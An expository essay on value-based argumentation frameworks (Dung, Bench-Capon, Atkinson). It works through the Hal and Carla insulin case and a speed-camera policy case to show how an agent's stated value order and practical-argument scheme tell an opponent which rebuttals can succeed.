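# Explaining an Agent's Reasoning by Its Ethical Commitments, So That an Opponent Can Answer It

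## Arguments, attacks and values

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that models reasoning as a contest between arguments. Its programs represent each argument as an object, record which arguments conflict, and compute which ones a reasonable party could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another, the conclusion. A theoretical argument supports a claim about how things are, and a practical argument justifies a course of action. One idea in the work on practical arguments is that an agent (a person, an institution or a piece of software) becomes easier to understand and to rebut accurately once it states the values or principles behind its arguments.

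In *Agreeing to Differ*, the computer scientist Bench-Capon gives an example of a dispute over values. Many people argue that the United Kingdom must spend more on its universities to maintain their standards. The government replies that this would mean raising taxes, and treats that objection as decisive. The academics accept that it counts against their argument but deny that it is enough to defeat it. The two sides disagree because the academics care more about university standards and the government cares more about whatever an unchanged tax rate protects, not because either has missed a fact or made a faulty inference. Bench-Capon contrasts this with disagreements that come from ignorance, from failure to draw an inference, or from refusal to accept a conclusion that someone has demonstrated. Education, explanation or goodwill can resolve those disagreements, but not the one over universities.

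His account of such disputes comes from Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher with a background in law, who wrote *The New Rhetoric* (1958) with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca. Perelman held that people oppose each other over a decision because they differ over which rule applies, which ends to consider, what meaning to give to values, and how to interpret and characterise the facts, "not because they commit some error of logic or calculation". Two parties can agree on every fact and still describe the facts differently. Perelman drew his evidence from the courts, where each party appeals to different values and the judge looks to the values that the legislature meant to protect.

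Perelman's other contribution was the idea of an audience. A speaker always addresses an argument to somebody, and its success depends partly on who that is. A speaker who wants to persuade must therefore argue from the audience's values rather than their own. Bench-Capon accepts the odd consequence that a speaker may have to offer reasoning they do not find persuasive. He does not think this makes the speaker insincere, since the speaker believes the conclusion on other grounds. He also allows that a speaker may have to learn the audience's values during the dialogue.

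Rational people can differ like this about actions, even though they ought to converge on facts. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain why, using an idea from the philosopher John Searle. There is only one actual world with one past, so beliefs about it have to fit it, whatever people wish were true. But there are many possible futures, and in deciding what to do people try to make the world fit what they want. People who want different things can therefore reach different answers without anyone reasoning badly. Their example is the US Supreme Court, which split five to four in almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018. The four dissenters publish their reasons, and nobody thinks they are irrational.

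### The argument graph

The standard formal tool for such conflicts comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung ignores what arguments are about and keeps only the record of which attacks which. An argumentation framework, or argument graph, is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs drawn from AR. On paper it is a set of dots with arrows between them. Four definitions do most of the work:

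- A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- An argument A is acceptable with respect to S if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B. In other words, S defends A.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and every member of S is acceptable with respect to S.
- S is a preferred extension if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.

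A preferred extension is thus a position someone could hold in full. It does not contradict itself, it answers every attack, and no more arguments can be added without losing one of those properties. Every argument graph has at least one preferred extension, because the empty set is always admissible. Sometimes the empty set is the only one, as when a graph contains a single argument that attacks itself.

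Dung's example is a dispute between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that her government cannot negotiate with his because his does not recognise hers. He replies that hers does not recognise his either. She answers that his is a terrorist government, which would excuse her side's refusal. Her two arguments are i1 and i2, and his is a. Then i1 and a attack each other, i2 attacks a, and nothing attacks i2. The set {i1, i2} is admissible because it is conflict-free and i2 attacks a, the only argument that attacks i1. It is also the only preferred extension. This result fits the principle Dung set out to formalise, that the person who has the last word wins.

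If the quarrel stops one step earlier, after his reply, only i1 and a remain, and each attacks the other. The set {i1} is admissible because its only attacker is a, which i1 attacks. By the same reasoning, {a} is admissible. The set {i1, a} is not conflict-free, so there are two preferred extensions, {i1} and {a}, and the graph shows no difference between the two positions. Dung gives a better-known example, in which Nixon was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably was one because he was a Quaker. A cautious reasoner, who accepts only what Dung calls the grounded extension, accepts neither argument, while a bolder one may accept either. As Atkinson and Bench-Capon observe, the theory offers no reason to choose one over the other.

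The universities dispute has this same structure if each side's argument counts as an attack on the other's. Both positions are defensible, and the graph alone can't settle which to accept. Choosing between them requires something from outside the graph, and the obvious candidate is what the parties care about. In Dung's theory, an attack always succeeds unless something else in the graph counters it, which seems too strict for practical questions. Atkinson and Bench-Capon imagine Sarah, who cannot afford a holiday if she buys a new car. The case for the car attacks the case for the holiday, but if Sarah prefers the holiday, she can reject the attack and keep her old car. For Jeremy, who loves cars, the same attack succeeds. An attack that succeeds for a given audience is called a defeat. Value-based argumentation frameworks label each argument with a value to distinguish defeats from other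 attacks.

### Where an argument can give way

A graph of arguments shows that one argument attacks another, but not which part it attacks. Identifying that part requires looking inside the argument. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, a tutorial on a method for building arguments from premises and inference rules, distinguishes three parts that can be attacked and illustrates them with a single running story.

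Suppose we believe that John was in Holland Park this morning. Holland Park is in London, so we conclude that he was in London. Then Jan reports that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. Jan's report attacks the premise that John was in the park. Attacking a premise is usually called undermining (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013, *The Value of Values*).

Suppose next that the belief about the park has a reason behind it: we were jogging there and saw him, and our senses are usually accurate. The claim that John was in the park is now itself a conclusion, and Jan's report contradicts it. This is a rebutting attack. (In ordinary speech a rebuttal is any counterargument, and the word keeps that wider sense when it stands alone.)

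Then we learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in Holland Park that morning and that Jan is his friend, so Jan has a reason to lie. This new information attacks the step from "Jan says so" to "it is so", which relies on witnesses usually telling the truth. It does not dispute that Jan gave his report, and it is not evidence about where John was. An attack on the step from premises to conclusion is called undercutting.

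An undercutting attack commits an opponent to very little because, unlike a rebutting attack, it needs no rival account of what happened. If the premises logically guarantee the conclusion, as in the inference from Holland Park to London, the step itself can't be attacked. Anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion, so an opponent can only reject it by denying a premise.

Practical arguments can be attacked in more ways than factual ones. Bench-Capon writes them in the form "do action A in circumstances C, because that would promote some good G". An opponent can say that the circumstances are not as described, that A would not promote G, or that a different action B, which rules out A, would also promote G. These replies correspond fairly closely to the attacks on a factual argument. The opponent can also make two replies that have no factual counterpart, by denying that G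 is worth promoting at all or by saying that B would promote a different good, H, that matters more.

The government's reply to the universities is of this last sort, but an academic who hears only "no" cannot tell whether the government doubts that standards are at risk, doubts that money would help, or accepts both and cares more about taxes. Each reason calls for a different answer. For example, figures on falling standards would not persuade a government that already believes standards are at risk but cares more about taxes.

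### Values, orders and principles

Atkinson and Wyner define a value as a social interest that a person or agent wishes to promote. They give the example of liberty, equality and fraternity, the French national motto. Values are abstract and apply across situations, whereas norms and attitudes usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. People also give values different degrees of importance.

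That last feature is what makes a value order, a party's ranking of its values from most to least important. An opponent learns little from a list of a party's values, because most people endorse most of the usual ones. Many voters who value both liberty and equality vote differently on taxing wealth because they rank the two differently. Three values allow six strict rankings and five values allow 120, and in the formal theory each ranking defines a different audience. Two people who rank the values identically count as the same audience, even if they have little else in common.

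An ethical principle is closer to a norm, a rule for what to do when certain conditions hold, such as "never raise taxes to fund a service that could charge for itself". A government could follow that rule without ranking any values, or rank low taxes above good universities and still not follow it. A principle can also settle whether a tiny gain in a higher value is worth an enormous loss in a lower one, which a ranking leaves open.

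A value, order or principle counts as an "ethical commitment" if the agent has declared it or was built to follow it, and if other people can hold the agent to it. These conditions matter because an opponent cannot argue from a value that the agent mentions once and then ignores.

### Explaining a decision to an opponent

Most discussion of explanation in artificial intelligence concerns explanations given to a friendly recipient. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes that case from the hostile one. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants to give the doctors who use it the most helpful explanations it can, because both want the tool to work. But a bank that has refused a loan expects that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has an incentive to give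 one that leaves nothing to challenge.

Their paper concerns after-the-fact explanations of statistical models, such as "your low income was relevant". Many such explanations can fit a single decision, and the bank can pick whichever suits it. An agent in a moral dispute is in a somewhat different technical situation but has a similar incentive, since it too could cite whichever value sounds best. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes how an explainer can nudge the recipient into accepting a decision that has no good justification by offering a seemingly rational basis for it. The recipient's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation was good.

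Aims can conflict for legitimate reasons. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) notes that a defendant may want to challenge a decision as discriminatory, while a lender may fear, with some reason, that an applicant who understands the system too well will game it.

Unlike a trusting user, an opponent needs enough information to contest a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish this from information that helps someone get a better result next time. A rejected job applicant who is told that one more internship would have won an interview knows how to improve, but not whether the rejection was wrong. To contest it, the applicant needs enough information to demand that the employer revoke it. Huang and Grote add that the person who received the decision bears the burden of finding the error, so what that person gets to see matters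 even more.

European law has a similar requirement. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must be able to understand and challenge the decision. The firm responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data, and providing an algorithm is not enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result.

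Those two pieces of information suggest a general test for an explanation given to an opponent. It has to show something the opponent could deny, and what would follow from the denial. "We considered your request carefully" does neither, but "More money for universities would require a tax rise, and we rank the benefits of the present tax rate above university standards" does both. An academic can dispute that the money has to come from taxes, and if that succeeds, the government's objection fails. The academic can also dispute the ranking, since the objection fails for anyone who ranks the two the other way round.

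An argument graph can meet the second half of the test exactly. In the example of the two countries at war, if the man argues that his government is not a terrorist one and the woman cannot answer him, her argument i2 is defeated. Then i1 and a attack each other again, with i1 in one preferred extension and a in the other. The man has avoided defeat but has not won, and to win he would need another attack on i1. He could have worked this out from the graph before he spoke.

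Researchers differ over how much of an agent's reasoning an opponent has to see. Bench-Capon's work emphasizes how the agent ranks its values. Other researchers would show the opponent the whole practical argument (its facts, its goal and the link from the goal to the value), the principle that selected the action, or an argument graph that the opponent can change. How useful any of this is depends on three disputed questions: whether disclosure helps the agent or only helps its opponent, whether people judge arguments by the values behind them, and whether the values a language model states are the ones that drive its behavior.

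## How a stated value order shows which rebuttals can succeed

An opponent who knows how an agent ranks its values can work out which counterarguments would change the agent's position and which the agent could accept as true and still ignore. Bench-Capon formalizes this by adding values and audiences to Dung's argument graph.

### The value-based framework

A value-based argumentation framework, or VAF, has five parts, ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩:

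- AR and attacks are the arguments and the arrows between them, as in Dung's theory.
- V is a set of values with at least one member.
- val is a function that gives each argument exactly one value, the one that accepting the argument promotes or defends.
- P is the set of audiences, with up to one for each possible ranking of the values.

Argument X defeats argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank val(Y) above val(X).

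An attack fails only if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. It succeeds if the attacker's value ranks higher, if the two arguments share a value, or if the audience has no preference between the two values. Anyone who wants to dismiss an attack must therefore show that the audience prefers the attacked argument's value. An agent that has never ranked life against property cannot appeal to one to dismiss an attack based on the other. If an agent ranks no values at all, every attack succeeds, as in Dung's theory.

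Dung's other definitions still apply once "defeats" replaces "attacks", so each audience has its own preferred extensions. Finding them means deleting the attacks that fail for that audience and treating what remains as an ordinary argument graph. In the universities dispute, the tax argument's attack on the spending argument stays in the government's graph but is deleted from the academics' graph.

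### When the ranking matters and when it doesn't

Two parties who rank values differently may still accept the same arguments. Bench-Capon shows this with two small graphs. In each, four arguments form a ring in which a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks d, and d attacks a. The graphs differ only in which value is assigned to each argument.

In the first ring the values alternate, so a and c carry value v1 while b and d carry v2. An audience that ranks v1 first deletes the attacks of b on c and of d on a. Nothing then defeats a or c, and together they defeat b and d, so the accepted set is {a, c}. By the same reasoning, an audience that ranks v2 first accepts {b, d}, so the two audiences have no accepted argument in common.

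In the second ring, the neighbouring arguments a and b share the value v1, and c and d share v2. If v1 ranks first, d's attack on a fails, so a stands and defeats b. Since b is c's only attacker, c also stands and defeats d. If v2 ranks first, b's attack on c fails, so c stands and defeats d. Since d is a's only attacker, a also stands and defeats b. Both audiences therefore accept {a, c}.

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is accepted under every ranking of the values, subjectively acceptable if it is accepted under at least one, and indefensible if it is accepted under none. In the second ring, a and c are objectively acceptable and b and d are indefensible, so an opponent doesn't need to ask how the agent ranks v1 and v2. In the first ring, that ranking determines which arguments are accepted.

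Adding values can also remove agreement that would exist under Dung's theory. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* gives an example in which a "red" argument attacks a "blue" one, which attacks a second blue one. In Dung's theory, everyone accepts the first and third arguments. An audience that ranks blue above red disregards the first attack, so it accepts the second argument and rejects the third.

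### Hal and Carla

The worked example comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, and the legal scholar George Christie later took it up. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he falls into a coma he rushes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, but he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation? Bench-Capon's final graph has six arguments and two values:

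- A (life): Hal may use another person's property to save his life. A attacks E.
- B (property): It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. B attacks A.
- C (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. C attacks B and F.
- D (life): Nobody should die because they are poor, so Hal may take the insulin even if he cannot pay. D attacks C.
- E (property): Poverty is no excuse for theft, and the law prosecutes starving people who steal food. E attacks D.
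- F (life): By using the insulin, Hal endangers Carla's life. F attacks A.

The debate builds up in stages, and each new argument may or may not change what an audience accepts.

| Arguments in play | Accepted if life ranks first | Accepted if property ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| A, B, C, D | {A, B, D} | {A, C, D} |
| A, B, C, D, E | {A, B, D} | {A, C, E} |
| A, B, C, D, E, F | {B, D, E, F} | {A, C, E} |

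With only the first three arguments, both audiences agree that Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it, which seems to be Coleman's view. Christie did not want to insist on payment. His argument, D, is that a Hal too poor to pay would still be justified, so payment cannot be a condition even for a Hal who has the money. For an audience that ranks life first, D defeats C, which leaves B with no undefeated attacker. B still fails to defeat A, because B rests on property. This audience therefore accepts A, B and D, and concludes that Hal owes nothing.

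Suppose someone wants to argue that Christie must pay compensation. The natural reply to D is E, that poverty does not excuse theft. E fails against a life-first opponent because it is a property argument and D is a life argument. E does lead a property-first opponent to reject D, but this does not help C, because D's attack on C had already failed for that opponent.

Bench-Capon turns this into a general shortcut. An opponent can trace back from an argument to its attacker, then to the attacker's attacker, and stop as soon as a value repeats. Here, C carries property, D carries life, and E carries property again. If life ranks first, E cannot defeat D, and if property ranks first, D cannot defeat C. E therefore makes no difference to C under either ranking, and the opponent can see this from the value labels without knowing how Christie ranks them.

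The effect of F, the argument about Carla's safety, does depend on the ranking. F carries the same value as A, so its attack on A succeeds for every audience unless another argument defeats F. Only C attacks F. For a life-first audience that attack fails, so F defeats A. Nothing then defeats E, and the accepted set becomes {B, D, E, F}. For a property-first audience, C defeats both F and B, so F fails as a rebuttal and A survives.

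F takes away A, which Christie wanted to keep, without making a life-first opponent accept C. One of the two final sets contains both A and C, and the other contains neither, so anyone who wants to say that Hal may take the insulin must now rank property first and accept compensation. Bench-Capon also built a dialogue game on this graph, in which one player presses such choices on the other. Getting a life-first opponent to accept C would require a life-based attack on D. Bench-Capon's graph doesn't contain one, but it might be "A debt that Hal can pay off later puts nobody's life at risk." If that argument stood and F had not been raised, the opponent would again accept A and C.

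In the full graph, the attacks run in a loop of five, from A to E to D to C to B and back to A, with F as an alternative to B. Under Dung's theory, the only preferred extension is the empty set, so the theory doesn't help decide which arguments to accept. Once the audience ranks the two values, the same graph gives a definite position. Argument E is accepted under either ranking, and Bench-Capon notes that it is also the only one enshrined in law.

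### Choosing an attack on a property-first opponent

Suppose an opponent ranks property first and holds {A, C, E}, and a critic thinks Hal should have stayed out of the house. The critic can't defeat A with B or F, because C defeats both, so the critic has to defeat C. D attacks C but fails because its value, life, ranks lower than C's. Any other argument from the value of life would fail for the same reason.

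An attack based on property would succeed, such as "An owner's right includes deciding whether to part with the thing at all, so paying afterwards does not undo the taking." Nothing in the graph attacks this argument. With C defeated, B and F both stand, and A is defeated. The opponent is left with B, E, F and the new argument, and must conclude that Hal was not justified.

Because the new argument shares C's value, it would defeat C for a life-first audience too. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* gives the general rule for graphs with two values. To make an objectively acceptable argument indefensible, the critic must attack it, or an argument that defends it, with an argument that has the same value. An attack based on the other value can at most make the argument's acceptance depend on how the audience ranks the two values.

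A critic who doesn't know how an opponent ranks values has one safe choice, which is to argue from the same value as the argument under attack. Knowing the ranking gives the critic more options. If that argument's value stands third in the opponent's order, arguments from the top three values can defeat it, and the critic needn't prepare any from the fourth value down. The critic can defeat an argument that appeals to the opponent's highest value only by arguing from that same value or disputing the facts.

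Bench-Capon treats "fact" as a value that every audience must rank first, reasoning that letting a preference outweigh a fact is wishful thinking. If Hal has no money and no prospect of any, that fact defeats C under either ranking. A then fails under either ranking too, because F defeats it if life ranks first, and B and F both defeat it if property does.

Bench-Capon's own factual argument supports Hal. Suppose Carla has plenty of insulin. This attacks F, since her life is then in no danger, and both audiences accept A. But suppose somebody else says her supply is low. The two claims attack each other, and because both count as fact, no ranking of values can decide between them. A life-first audience accepts A if it believes the first claim and rejects A if it believes the second. A property-first audience accepts A either way, because C already rules out F. So finding out how much insulin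 Carla had is worthwhile only if the opponent ranks life first. Showing when a fact is worth checking may be the most practical benefit of a stated order, since checking facts is often the part of a dispute that takes the most work.

### Why rank values and not arguments

An agent could also state which arguments it prefers without giving values, as in the preference-based frameworks other researchers have built. Lisowski (2018), in *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, thinks values are better for justifying decisions, because they ensure that an agent treats one argument as stronger than another only when it has a reason to.

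Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007) point out in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* that a preference for one argument over another has almost no consequences for the rest of the debate, whereas a ranking of values applies to every pair of arguments with those values. Suppose an agent dismisses B's attack on A on the ground that life matters more than property. It can no longer use C, a property argument, to answer F, a life argument. Had the agent said only that it found A more convincing than B, it could have used C against F without contradicting itself. A declared ranking is an ethical commitment because an opponent can hold the agent to it.

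### What a known order saves in computation

The benefits so far depend on being able to compute what an audience accepts. Bench-Capon proves that an audience that ranks all the values has exactly one preferred extension, and that it is not empty, provided no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. Every cycle then contains at least two values, so somewhere on it an argument with the cycle's lowest-ranked value attacks an argument with a higher one. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. A finite graph without cycles has some arguments that nothing attacks. The audience accepts those, rejects the arguments they attack, and repeats the process on what remains until every argument is settled.

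The procedure for finding the accepted set follows the proof. It first deletes the attacks that fail. It then accepts every argument with no remaining attacker, removes the arguments these defeat, and repeats these two steps until every argument has been accepted or removed. For the life-first audience in the full Hal and Carla graph, the first pass accepts D and F and removes C and A, and the second pass accepts B and E. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks.

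The condition about cycles excludes some real cases. If Hal and Carla both needed the last dose, the arguments for each would attack each other, and both would rest on the value of life, so ranking the values would not settle which argument wins. Bench-Capon regards most single-value cycles as a sign of faulty reasoning, but he allows that some are inescapable dilemmas. In those cases the opponent cannot tell from a stated order which side the agent will take.

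Without a known order, the opponent has to ask whether any ranking accepts a given argument, or whether all of them do. The obvious method is to try the rankings one at a time, and ten values have 3,628,800 of them. Bench-Capon and colleagues show that no clever shortcut is likely to work in every case:

- Deciding whether at least one ranking accepts an argument is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" is quick to check, since anyone can run the procedure on the ranking that someone proposes, but nobody knows a method that is always quick at finding such a ranking.
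- Deciding whether every ranking accepts an argument is coNP-complete. Here a "no" is quick to check, because a single ranking that rejects the argument is enough.
- Suppose that one party has declared only that it ranks v above w, and another only the reverse. Deciding whether the first party could accept an argument that the second never could is Dp-complete, which is at least as hard as either of the problems above.

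The proof of the first result reuses the ring with alternating values. It starts from a standard logic problem: whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a formula true. Each variable becomes a ring of four arguments with two values of its own, and ranking one of those values above the other sets the variable to true or false. Further arguments stand for the clauses of the formula, and the argument in question survives only if the rings defeat every clause argument. The construction uses 2n + 1 values for a formula with n variables, so the number of values grows with the number of variables.

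The third result suggests that if an agent reveals how it ranks only one pair of values, its opponent's problem may still be hard in the worst case.

How often the worst case occurs is a separate question. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, surveyed 57 articles and found that complexity was the most common limitation. They cite a result by Kim and colleagues that the first problem stays hard even when no value belongs to more than two arguments. But such a graph has at least half as many values as arguments, and Bench-Capon expects real disputes to have many arguments and few values, often only two. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also point to later work by Dunne, who looked at which values conflict with which and identified a large class of graphs for which both problems can be solved quickly.

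In a dispute over two values, knowing an agent's value order saves very little computation. Someone who doesn't know whether Christie ranks life or property first can run the procedure once for each order and get both accepted sets within seconds, but can't compute which set is Christie's. The complexity results make a strong case for disclosure when an agent balances a dozen values, but in a case like Hal and Carla's, the main benefit is learning the opponent's value order.

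An opponent can also get that information without asking for it. Bench-Capon and colleagues give a fast procedure that takes a set of arguments and finds a value ranking under which exactly those arguments are accepted, or reports that none exists. In the set {A, C, E}, A attacks E, so both can be accepted only if property ranks above life. The procedure then checks that members of the set defeat B, D and F under that ranking, which they do. An agent that reveals everything it accepts may therefore also reveal much of its value order. Revealing one accepted argument is much less informative, and deciding whether any ranking accepts that argument is again the hard question.

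This assumes that the agent has an order to state. Searle argued that people usually form their preferences by reasoning about what to do, rather than starting with a finished ranking. Bench-Capon and colleagues agree, and let a party begin with the arguments it wants to keep and those it wants to reject, then work out along the way which preferences it must adopt. On their account, a ranking an agent announces at the outset may be provisional, and an opponent who relies on it may find that it changes when an awkward argument like F comes up.

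### Accepting an argument together with its attacker

An acceptable position in a VAF can contain both an argument and another that attacks it, which Dung's theory never allows. When life ranks first and F has not yet come up, the accepted set is {A, B, D}, although B attacks A. It seems fair to ask how someone can hold both that Hal may take the insulin and that it is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights.

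Bench-Capon and colleagues say that accepting an argument while retaining its attacker means something like "even though y, I will accept x". Their example is a person who grants that lower taxes would increase enterprise but opposes lowering them because social equality is more important. The retained attacker is useful to an opponent because it shows that the agent has already conceded B, so further proof that property rights matter would achieve nothing.

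But nobody can act on two arguments that recommend incompatible things. The three researchers therefore add a rule that people should act only on "effective" arguments, meaning accepted arguments whose attacks all succeed. In {A, B, D}, B is not effective because its attack on A fails. That leaves A and D, so Hal takes the insulin and does not have to pay, as Christie wanted.

The rule gives an odd result on the full graph. The property-first set {A, C, E} also contains an attack, since A attacks E and fails. The rule therefore makes A ineffective, which leaves an argument for compensating Carla but no effective argument for taking her insulin. The graph may be drawn wrongly. A person can consistently believe that mortal danger excuses taking something and that poverty does not, in which case A does not conflict with E. Deleting the arrow from A to E changes neither of the two final sets,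 but it makes A effective again. The rule for action thus depends on arrows that do not affect what the audience finally accepts, and the objection seems only partly answered.

### One value for each argument

The other objection is that a single word is a coarse label for an argument. A and F are both labelled "life", but A is about Hal's life and F is about Carla's. F defeats A for a life-first audience only because the graph treats the two lives as one value. If they were separate values, an audience that ranked Hal's life above Carla's would dismiss F and still accept A. An opponent who had heard only "I rank life first" would have chosen F, wrongly expecting it to succeed.

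One answer is to use finer labels. Bench-Capon and colleagues rework the case with twelve arguments and four values: Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's wealth and Carla's wealth. If Hal has no money, Coleman's position requires ranking Carla's life above Hal's wealth, and Christie's requires ranking Hal's life above Carla's wealth. They conclude that Coleman and Christie disagree about whose interests to favour when someone has to choose, so the label "life against property" misdescribed their dispute.

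It also hid a question of fact. The two preferences are compatible, since a person could put anybody's life above anybody's wealth. But in the reworked graph, Coleman's position includes the claim that Carla has no money, and Christie's that she has some and can buy more insulin. An opponent of either might do better to ask how much money Carla has than to argue about values.

Finer labels give an agent more to disclose, and give an opponent more to work through if the agent stays silent, because four values allow 24 strict rankings where two allow only two. Agreement also becomes rarer. Bench-Capon points out that an argument under attack can be objectively acceptable only if there are fewer values than arguments. If every argument has its own value, some audience will always rank the attacker's value highest. The ranking is then little more than a list of the agent's favorite arguments,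 and it no longer binds the agent across different cases.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's remedy is for the arguer to state both the action's goal and the value that goal promotes, which gives an opponent a specific claim to deny.

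## Why an opponent also needs the facts, the goal and the link to the value

Suppose a government announces that it will install speed cameras because it values human life. A motorist who objects has little to argue against. The government may expect drivers to slow down when they see a camera, or it may expect them to keep speeding and pay fines. It may have rejected driver training as too expensive, or it may never have considered training at all. Each possibility calls for a different reply, and a motorist who knew the government's complete value order still could not tell which one is true.

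### The scheme for practical arguments

Older schemes for practical arguments left values out. In one by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, an agent ought, roughly, to do A if G is a goal for the agent and doing A is enough to achieve G. A critic could then ask whether there are other ways to achieve G, whether A is possible, whether the agent has other goals, and whether A has other consequences. A critic of the cameras might point to driver training as another way to achieve the goal, but nothing in Walton's scheme could make training a better way.

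Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore add the reason for wanting the goal. Their scheme has five parts, which look like this for the cameras:

- Circumstances: many drivers speed, too many people die on the roads, and the state respects drivers' privacy.
- Action: the government installs speed cameras.
- New circumstances: most drivers keep to the limits, the number of deaths is acceptable, and the state intrudes more on privacy.
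- Goal: an acceptable number of road deaths.
- Value: life.

*Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) distinguishes the new circumstances, which include everything that results from an action, from the goal, which is only the part that someone acts to bring about. When someone installs cameras, the intrusion on privacy is a result but not the goal, so an announcement that gave only the goal would leave the intrusion out.

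The scheme is based on a model of states and the moves between them. Each move is a joint action j, in which every party makes one choice at the same time. The function τ(q, j) gives the state that results when the parties do j in state q. The function δ(q, q′, v) is + if moving from q to q′ promotes the value v, − if it demotes v, and = if it leaves v unchanged. The parties in the camera model are the government, the motorists and "Nature", which stands for whatever determines whether accidents fall. The model's values are life, freedom (mainly privacy), budget (the cost to the government) and compliance with speed limits.

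| The government's action | What follows | Promoted | Demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Drivers slow down and accidents fall | Life, compliance | Freedom |
| Cameras | Drivers slow down but accidents do not fall | Compliance | Freedom |
| Cameras | Drivers keep speeding | Budget (presumably through fines) | Freedom |
| Training | Drivers slow down and accidents fall | Life, compliance | Budget |
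| Training | Drivers keep speeding but crash less | Life | Budget |

### The critical questions

Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 17 critical questions that an opponent can ask about an argument of this form. An opponent who answers "no" to one of them, or in some cases "yes", has the start of a rebuttal.

Three of the questions concern the facts: whether the circumstances are as described, whether they are possible, and whether the action is possible. A critic might answer the first by saying that most drivers already keep to the limits, and the third by saying that the government could never install cameras on the proposed scale. One of the stated facts, that there are more road deaths than there should be, is partly a value judgment. An opponent should be wary of this, because a VAF places facts above every value, so a judgment accepted as a fact stays above them however the values are ranked.

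Another five questions concern consequences. A critic can deny that the cameras would have the stated effect, or grant the effect but deny that it achieves the goal, since slower traffic might not mean fewer deaths. The critic can also say that the new circumstances, or the goal, could never come about. The last question in this group, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon added later, is whether other people's actions could produce a different result. The critic accepts that τ(q, j) is the promised state but points out that the government controls only its own part of j. Drivers control the rest, and they may ignore the cameras. The government could answer that objection by raising fines, but this would not answer a critic who doubts that slower traffic saves lives.

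Four questions concern alternatives. The first three are whether another action could produce the same circumstances, achieve the same goal or promote the same value. Police patrols with their own cameras might produce much the same circumstances, and training could achieve the goal without the loss of privacy. More hospital beds would not reduce road deaths but would promote life, so a government that cares about life in general has to take that suggestion seriously, while one that has promised to reduce road deaths can reject it. The fourth question is whether the action rules out something that would promote a different value, as it might if the money could pay for either cameras or a new bus route.

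Three questions deal with side effects. Drivers who brake suddenly at cameras might cause crashes, which would demote the value the government cited. The cameras also intrude on privacy, which demotes a different value. A critic can also ask whether the cameras promote some other value, which can be an accusation about motive even though it sounds like a point in their favor. Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention people who might say that the real aim is to save money. They leave this attack out of their graph because it challenges the justification rather than the action. An opponent who wants to hold the government to its stated reasons would want the graph to include it.

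The last two questions are about the value. One is whether the goal promotes it. Someone who says that obeying speed limits promotes life has to explain how it does so on an empty road at night. The other is whether the value is legitimate. A critic might hold that obeying a speed limit has no worth apart from the harm it prevents.

### The same ranking and the same decision, for different reasons

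Atkinson and Bench-Capon build a VAF from this model. It contains three arguments for cameras, based on life, compliance and budget, and two for training, based on life and compliance. The loss of freedom counts against cameras, and the cost counts against training. The VAF also includes factual doubts about what drivers will do and whether slower driving saves lives.

Suppose the government ranks budget first, then life, freedom and compliance. If drivers will slow down and slower driving will save lives, the government installs cameras to save lives. The objection from freedom fails because life ranks above freedom, and the objection from cost defeats training. If drivers will keep speeding instead, the argument from life fails, but the government still installs the cameras, now to raise money.

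The ranking and the decision are the same in both cases, so a motorist who knows only these can't tell which argument to attack. The obvious objection, that drivers will ignore the cameras, defeats the argument from life but not the argument from budget. A better objection in the graph is that drivers will slow down but deaths will not fall. If the motorist can show this, the arguments from life and from budget both fail. The only remaining argument for cameras is from compliance, a value ranked below freedom, so the objection from freedom defeats it.

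Other rankings change the decision. If budget comes first and freedom ranks above life, the government does nothing. If freedom comes first and life ranks above budget, it trains drivers. (Atkinson and Bench-Capon print the order for this last result as freedom, budget, life, compliance. That seems to be a slip, because the objection from cost would then defeat training as well.)

If life ranks above both freedom and budget, cameras and training are tied. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would choose training because the government then doesn't have to override the objection from freedom, though it does have to override the one from cost. A government that cared more about its budget than about freedom could use the same reasoning to choose cameras, so an opponent would need to know how the government ranks freedom and budget.

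Members of the public can use the scheme without learning this notation. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe Parmenides, a website on which a government presents a policy and its justification. Visitors work through a series of pages and mark which parts they reject: the circumstances, the action, the consequences or the value. The policymaker can then see which part most people dispute, which a petition doesn't show. Researchers have tried the system on fox hunting, the justification for the 2003 Iraq war, and speed cameras.

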